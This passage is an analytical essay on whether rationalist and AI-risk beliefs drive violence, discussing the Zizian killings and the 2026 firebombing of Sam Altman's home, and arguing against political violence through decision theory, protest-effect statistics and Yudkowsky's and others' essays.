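In an earlier LessWrong discussion of LaSota that was more skeptical of the essay, one commenter admitted that "memetic immune disorder" had never stuck as a useful concept and asked for examples. Someone replied with the example of a person whose skill at arguing grows while their conscience stays the same, so they start talking themselves into the selfish choice every time. This is plausible, but that person is making excuses, while PhilGoetz was describing sincere people who follow a doctrine too faithfully.

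Another comment pointed out that it is hard to tell going badly wrong from correcting a collective moral failing, especially from the inside. The same difficulty applies to PhilGoetz's abolitionist. Future generations may well look back on factory farming with horror, in which case the vegans will have been right about something most people ignored. But we can judge the killings without settling the moral status of animals, because shooting a border agent doesn't free any animals.

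### Common beliefs, taken literally

The explanation most favorable to PhilGoetz's thesis is that members took widespread radical views literally. Many vegans say that meat is murder, and many anarchists say that landlords are parasites and that the government has no legitimate authority. Nearly all of them live peacefully among meat-eaters and pay their rent. On this account, the Zizians lost whatever keeps most people with these views from acting on them.

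One LessWrong user replied that few people who take these views seriously ever kill anyone, so the views can't be the main explanation. This user also thought that only the group's stranger doctrines could explain actions so reckless and so unlikely to achieve anything. Another user answered that militants with similar politics have killed before, citing the Bonnot Gang of anarchist robbers in France before the First World War and the Red Army Faction in West Germany.

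These precedents show that people can become violent without a theory of brain hemispheres. But both were small underground groups, so they fit an explanation based on group life at least as well as one based on literal belief.

A bigger problem for the literal-belief account is that the violence doesn't follow from the beliefs. A LessWrong user who shares the group's horror at animal farming argued that if you kill a meat-eater, you lose your own life or freedom and prevent only that person's future consumption, while persuading one to become vegan prevents about as much suffering, is legal, and leaves you free to persuade others. Even someone who had decided on violence would presumably start with the people who run the meat industry.

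Another user objected that movements often benefit from having a peaceful wing and a violent one, as Irish republicans did with Sinn Féin and the IRA. That might explain attacks on well-chosen targets, but not the killings of a landlord, a member's parents and an agent at a traffic stop.

The group also seems to have applied its principles selectively. One participant in *Thread for Sense-Making* remarked that LaSota condemned giving in to blackmail, yet someone paid $10,000 in bail to get her out of jail. The participant compared this to Christians who insist on following the whole Bible until they reach the part about selling their possessions. Bail isn't quite blackmail, which weakens the example. If the comparison is fair, the members still had ordinary blind spots, which spared them inconvenience but didn't protect other people.

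The claim that people took ideas too seriously is more plausible for LaSota's followers than for LaSota herself. In the earlier discussion, one person doubted that this was what had gone wrong, because the group's behavior seemed too random. Another agreed about LaSota but thought it explained much about the people drawn to her, who had adopted her bizarre theories. If so, they made the mistake Scott Alexander warned about: being moved by arguments they couldn't evaluate. They needed more resistance to a new idea, but it isn't clear that they had lost an old protection.

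### Never surrendering

Abstract reasoning may have done the most direct damage through decision theory. Under timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky devised, a person chooses as though her choice also settled what other people predict she will do. If a blackmailer can tell in advance who will pay, someone who would never pay gets no threats. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though paying might look cheaper once a threat arrives.

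A participant in *Thread for Sense-Making* writes that LaSota extended this reasoning to the police, and once closed her eyes and made officers carry her out of her home. The participant suspects that similar reasoning lies behind shooting at officers, namely that people will stop trying to arrest you if they get shot for it. This is a guess about the Vermont case, and a sympathizer has denied that LaSota believed in always escalating.

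Such a policy works only if the other side's behavior depends on it, which other LessWrong users identified as the weak point. Let *p* be the chance that police try to arrest someone who would surrender, and *q* the chance that they try to arrest someone who would fight. If *A* is the harm an arrest does her and *F* the harm a gunfight does her, fighting is the better policy for her only when *qF* < *pA*. If a gunfight is 20 times as bad for her as an arrest, her reputation has to prevent more than 95 percent of the arrest attempts she would otherwise face for fighting to be the better policy. This calculation leaves out the harm to the officers.

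An agent who makes a routine stop hasn't studied the driver's decision theory, so *q* will usually be about the same as *p*. It may even be higher. Testimony reported by WHYY suggests that it was higher in the Maryland arrests, because the group's reputation helped to get them arrested. A landowner had given LaSota and Zajko until morning to leave, but he changed his mind and called the police. A state trooper testified that the landowner called because he was afraid of what would happen if he asked them to go. The trooper had just heard about a news article on the six deaths, and he testified that the coverage and the group's tactical gear made him more suspicious.

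The same testimony suggests that the theory didn't govern everything they did. LaSota told the trooper that the three were willing to leave, though they had ammunition on their gun belts, and people committed to escalating every confrontation wouldn't have offered to leave.

### Sleep, isolation and the wish to belong

Several explanations don't depend on a chain of argument. LaSota's writings describe "unihemispheric sleep", in which one half of the brain sleeps while the other stays awake. Participants in *Thread for Sense-Making* describe the technique as going short of sleep, closing one eye and keeping the other occupied. It can't work as described, because each human eye sends signals to both hemispheres. But one participant points out that keeping a drowsy person on the edge of sleep resembles hypnosis, and that someone who expects to find two personalities may well produce them, then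 take them as proof of the theory. Salamon developed a similar worry about her own exercise, internal double crux.

Lack of sleep also makes it harder to doubt what you hear, and cults have long exploited this. It is unclear how many members practiced the technique. LaSota wrote that she had stumbled on it as a way to keep watch alone. A sympathizer says a critic invented the detailed procedure now circulating online.

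Isolation is easier to document. Barmann reports that Bauckholt broke off contact with friends around the summer of 2023 and helped pay for places where the group appears to have stayed. An acquaintance who had lost touch a couple of years earlier remembered Bauckholt as a nonviolent nerd, perhaps overzealous about protecting a community, and couldn't understand what had happened. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion said that some later recruits had defended the group's side of the story online before they accepted its ideology.

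Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had proposed a general account of this kind in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023). ("EAs" are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) He had LaSota's circle in mind, among other cases, and thinks this happens mainly because people want to fit in. In a group with demanding ideals, insecure members try to prove their commitment, moderate ones leave, and the standard rises for those who remain. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) likewise treats isolation from outsiders as a danger sign.

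If Habryka is right, PhilGoetz's advice to be wary of being at odds with everyone around you would only have tied recruits more closely to the group.

Some people dispute that there was a group in this sense. One self-described Zizian describes a loose set of people who read each other's blogs and argued, with nobody in charge. Another LessWrong user thinks this description confuses LaSota's readers with a much smaller circle that coordinated in secret. The trials may show whether anyone was giving instructions, and to whom. For now, group pressure fits the known facts better than the loss of antibodies, mainly because it explains why the accused came from one small circle when thousands of people had read the same arguments.

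### Where AI comes in

None of these explanations relies much on AI-risk arguments. According to Barmann, the group reasoned that AI is going to take control of the Earth, so humans should set it an example by how they treat innocent animals. This is an argument for kindness, and stabbing a landlord does not follow from it. None of the six people who died is reported to have been building AI. The disputes before the deaths concerned an eviction, a witness, a family rift and a traffic stop.

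AI may have mattered earlier. Brennan thinks that the rationalist community's founding essays implicitly promise readers a place in a small elite that will shape humanity's future, and someone who believes she has such a place may put up with a lot to keep it. Concern about AI also helped create the community in which LaSota found her followers. She once directed a protest at that community, at a CFAR alumni reunion in 2019. When a participant in *Thread for Sense-Making* observed that the murders had not been against rationalists, someone answered "Yet", citing earlier reports of threats. But the eviction, the hostility to police and the contempt for people who eat meat would remain even without any beliefs about AI.

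## Does believing that AI may kill everyone lead to violence?

AI had little to do with the deaths linked to the Zizians, but fear of AI seems to have been central to an attack in San Francisco in April 2026. Early on April 10, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and police arrested him there. Neither incident injured anyone.

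### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

The man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb who worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college (Rodriguez, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst...*, 2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", in which he allegedly urged people to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors. He also wrote of "our impending extinction" (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder*, 2026). If he was going to tell others to kill, he explained, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

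The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California prosecutors added eight charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home appears in federal court*. Two are for the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and the state charges carry up to life in prison. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, according to Newsday (2026).

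The prosecution and defense disagree about his state of mind. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in the spring that she saw no evidence of mental illness, only someone who understood "what he believed his mission to be" and tried to carry it out. His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and his parents say his mental health problems had begun recently. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that as of July 8 he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not yet seeking this. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

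Police have also considered whether he had help. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. Their motive was unclear, and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, so it doesn't belong in a count of attacks over AI.

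### What he wrote, and to whom

Moreno-Gama had spent time in online forums about the dangers of AI. One belonged to PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced systems. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI reports that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him.

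His language had become more urgent. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he called the development of AI "a race to the grave" and used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "close to midnight" and time to act. According to KRDO, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

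At some point he joined the forum of Stop AI, a more confrontational group whose founders had left PauseAI. He introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), members told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. This was several months before the attack. At least two groups that shared his fears had by then told him, more or less directly, that violence was unacceptable.

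Habryka explains the Zizians as insecure members of a demanding group competing to prove their commitment, but that explanation doesn't fit this case well. Someone who posts three messages every two months is under little pressure from the other members. PauseAI draws the opposite lesson, that the real danger comes from frightened people with no community to restrain them. PauseAI has an interest in saying so, and a warning or the threat of a ban may also drive a person away from the people best placed to talk him out of violence.

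### From belief to force

Critics of the AI-risk argument said that the belief is dangerous and that its peaceful adherents just haven't followed it to its conclusion. *Reason as memetic immune disorder* makes an argument of the same form, though none of the people quoted here on the attack seems to have cited it.

Some of the critics claimed only that talk of AI catastrophe helps cause violence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at what they had helped to incite, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). ("Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. This could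 be true even if violence makes no sense as a response to AI, because people often act on bad inferences.

The stronger claim is that violence does make sense if the AI-risk argument is right. One title puts it bluntly: *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI will soon kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. A small number of people are causing this.
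3. Attacking those people would prevent it, or at least make it much less likely.
4. People should do whatever it takes to prevent human extinction.

The conclusion is that anyone who accepts the first premise should use force. Critics tend to state only the first two premises and appeal to consistency, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the other two.

Whether PhilGoetz's thesis applies to peaceful believers depends largely on these premises. If all four hold for someone who believes in the danger, that person is peaceful only because of a blind spot, which more careful reasoning could remove. If the third or fourth is false, believers can think the matter through and still not hurt anyone.

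Whether AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on what people might do if they believed it. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that AI can't be that dangerous because violence in response would be terrible. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning deranged.

Some people don't accept the first premise. One LessWrong user argued that those who worry about AI don't know enough to say whether the risk is high, or whether a given measure would raise or lower it. The user gave the example of environmentalists who made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power. The argument resembles Scott Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness. But the critics' claim is about people who already accept the first premise.

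### Replaceable people

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise about as fully as anyone, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he rejects the second and third. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind decided to shut it down, its owners would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. He adds that no single researcher holds the crucial secret, so if one died, someone else would make a different advance a few months later.

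He contrasts this with causes in which small victories add up. Blocking one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but halting 5 percent of AI research wouldn't save 5 percent of humanity. In his view, everyone would still die, slightly later. He thinks only a ban that applies everywhere could work, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would also kill people in Texas. He wants a treaty that would put all the specialized chips for training and running large AI systems in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision.

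Yudkowsky admits that treaties also rest on force, but argues that people can predict lawful force and avoid it. A company can do so by obeying the treaty, whereas a vigilante's target can't look up the rules and comply. A commenter objected that states can be capricious too, and that Parliament had a better claim than Charles I to be upholding the law when it fought him. That's a fair point about states, but it does little to justify a lone attacker, who isn't enforcing any public rule.

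A more awkward objection, raised by one commenter, is that Yudkowsky blurs the claim that "violence doesn't help at all" with the claim that "violence helps less than peaceful methods do". An attack might cause some delay, and a person who expects the world to end in a few years might think that even a few weeks matter. But the delay would only help if people used it, and Yudkowsky thinks they need an agreement between mutually suspicious governments, backed by a public that takes the danger seriously. An attack that discredits the people asking for the agreement could easily do more harm than good.

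Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear weapons. People in 1945 who feared that every country would get the bomb did not attack the owners of uranium mines. They built a coalition, and eventually the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the bomb's spread. Readers replied that this cooperation came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. If countries will agree to a treaty only after a catastrophe, Yudkowsky's plan is unlikely to work, but that is no reason to think firebombs would work better.

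### Public support

Moreno-Gama's alleged remark about leading by example suggests that he may have wanted to show how serious the danger was or to inspire imitators, and may not have expected to stop AI by killing one man. Commenters on LessWrong offered similar guesses. One compared the tactic to a hunger strike, which also gets attention by showing how much someone is willing to suffer, but harms only the striker.

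Whether violence wins people over is partly an empirical question. Yudkowsky writes that, statistically, nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police forces, and that violent factions lose the public's sympathy. When readers asked for the statistics, one who had reviewed the research cited a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021). It combines experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, then rated how favorably they viewed the protesters' cause.

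| Type of protest | Effect on support (*d*) | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 0.25 | *p* < .00001 |
| Violent | −0.04 | *p* = .65; 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12 |

Here *d* is the difference between two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.25, the average person in the more favorable group is more favorable than about 60 percent of the other group. This effect is small but clear. The effect of violence is indistinguishable from zero, and its interval includes both a modest loss of support and a slight gain.

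The experiments support the claim that peaceful protest helps, but they don't establish that violence backfires, so their conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's. Even so, someone who attacked to win sympathy would risk lives and a long prison sentence for a tactic that had no effect on average, when a peaceful march would have helped.

One reader thought such experiments were badly flawed because successful violent groups intimidate people into not calling them violent, which no experiment with news articles can capture. The reader also suspected publication bias, because nobody wants to write or approve a paper showing that violent protest works. Both objections are reasonable, but the first applies to organizations strong enough to frighten a whole society, not to a man acting alone with a firebomb. The experiments may even understate the backlash against him, because "violent protest" covers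 much milder things than attempted murder.

The historical examples in the thread didn't settle much. One commenter mentioned the American and Russian revolutions, and someone replied that neither took place in a state with modern policing. The same commenter also pointed out that several members of the Weather Underground, which bombed government buildings in the 1970s, later got good university jobs, but that doesn't show that the bombings achieved the group's aims.

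### Reasoning that permits murder

If the only thing wrong with killing Altman is that it wouldn't work, then a more effective plan might be acceptable. Long arguments about effectiveness bothered some people on LessWrong, who had expected a plain statement that murder is wrong. Others answered that murder is of course wrong, but that saying so won't persuade someone already considering terrorism.

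When someone asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he replied that he had not said that, and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it he in effect argues against the fourth premise. He calls human brains "corrupted hardware", because evolution shaped people to feel sincerely that they should break the rules for everyone's benefit in situations where breaking them mostly benefited themselves. He concludes that a person who decides she must do something terrible for the greater good should treat that decision as evidence that her reasoning has gone wrong.

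Yudkowsky applies this to the philosophers' case in which killing one innocent person will certainly save five. He answers that a human being can't be in that position, because she can't be that certain, and she should distrust her feeling of certainty. The unilateralist's curse, which Salamon warned about, is another reason for distrust. Among thousands of people who fear AI, the one who attacks will probably have unusually bad judgment.

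The drawback of a rule like this is that it would also have stopped the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. But those officers were responding to a war and mass murder already under way, not to a forecast, and nobody needed a long chain of reasoning to see what Hitler was doing. An exception for cases like theirs would therefore not cover violence meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

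The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz allows no exceptions in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Philosophers will find counterexamples, but in practice an unconditional rule is harder to rationalize away than Yudkowsky's argument about replaceable executives. That argument depends on facts about the industry, and an angry person can persuade himself that the facts have changed.

Such a rule works like the ethical injunctions that a LessWrong user proposed teaching after the Zizian killings. Someone who closely examines Yudkowsky's reason for having such a rule can become more committed to it.

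### Illness, fanaticism and grievance

If Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors allege, he didn't get there by valid reasoning from the AI-risk argument. The simplest explanation is his lawyer's, that he was psychotic. Psychosis often takes its content from whatever a person was already worried about, so the extinction talk in his writings doesn't count against this explanation, and neither does the planning. In a letter to Altman at the end of the document, he allegedly wrote that if Altman survived, he would take it as "a sign from the divine", which nothing in the AI-risk argument would lead anyone to expect. But a single sentence is weak evidence for a diagnosis, and no court has ruled on his mental state.

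An essay on ideological fanaticism from February 2026, two months before the attack, does cite PhilGoetz and offers a more general explanation, attributing fanaticism to certainty, tribalism and a willingness to use any means. The last of these is the fourth premise. The essay's explanation improves on PhilGoetz's by identifying what has to be added to a belief before it becomes dangerous. Its claim about certainty needs qualifying, though, because Yudkowsky is extremely confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, yet he spends thousands of words arguing against violence. Confidence in one's own drastic remedy seems to matter more than confidence about the danger.

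Researchers who study extremism put more weight on grievance. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, objected to how technology was disrupting their lives, not to technology itself, and eventually turned to violence when nobody listened. Lubrano thinks that ignoring such concerns today could also lead to violence at the margins. He also warns against lumping together people who want to regulate AI with people who want to destroy technology, and against blaming violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

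Other incidents fit his account better than Moreno-Gama's case does. A few days before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a new datacenter, and the councilman found a note reading "No data centers". Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or datacenters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Residents who oppose datacenters mostly complain about electricity bills and noise, and people can be furious about those without believing that AI may cause human extinction.

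A sense that disaster is inevitable may also contribute to violence. In an article calling for less apocalyptic rhetoric, Tech Policy Press compares anti-technology violence with that of white supremacists who attack infrastructure to hasten the collapse of the current system. A sense of inevitability is hard to reconcile with the argument that believers are logically committed to violence, because someone who is sure that nothing can stop AI has no reason to think an attack would. If hopelessness makes people violent, it does so through despair or anger.

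### The peaceful majority

Very few people who accept the AI-risk argument have turned violent. Apart from Moreno-Gama, the most worrying case is Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group removed him, and he was still missing in April 2026.

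In contrast to these two cases, hundreds of scientists have signed a statement calling AI an extinction risk, and other people march, write to legislators or do research on AI safety. The heads of AI companies share the concern too. Altman himself has said that AI could lead to mass destruction, yet he is building it. People who hold roughly the same belief have responded so differently that the belief alone can't explain why one of them would throw a firebomb.

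A belief can make violence more likely even if nearly everyone who holds it is peaceful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people accept the AI-risk argument and two of them turn violent, while the rate among otherwise similar people is one in a million. Then 99.998 percent of the believers are peaceful, but they are still 20 times as likely as the others to turn violent. The real comparison would be hard to make, because a troubled young man who attacked someone over AI risk might otherwise have found another cause. The belief would then have affected whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone.

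If the rate stays the same, the number of attackers will grow with the number of believers. Agustín Covarrubias, who codirects Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from AI, doesn't blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he told the Washington Post that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a license for extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, sees peaceful protest as part of that effort, because it gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt thinks the protest groups help create the fear. They could both be right, since a group can frighten many people and also calm most of them.
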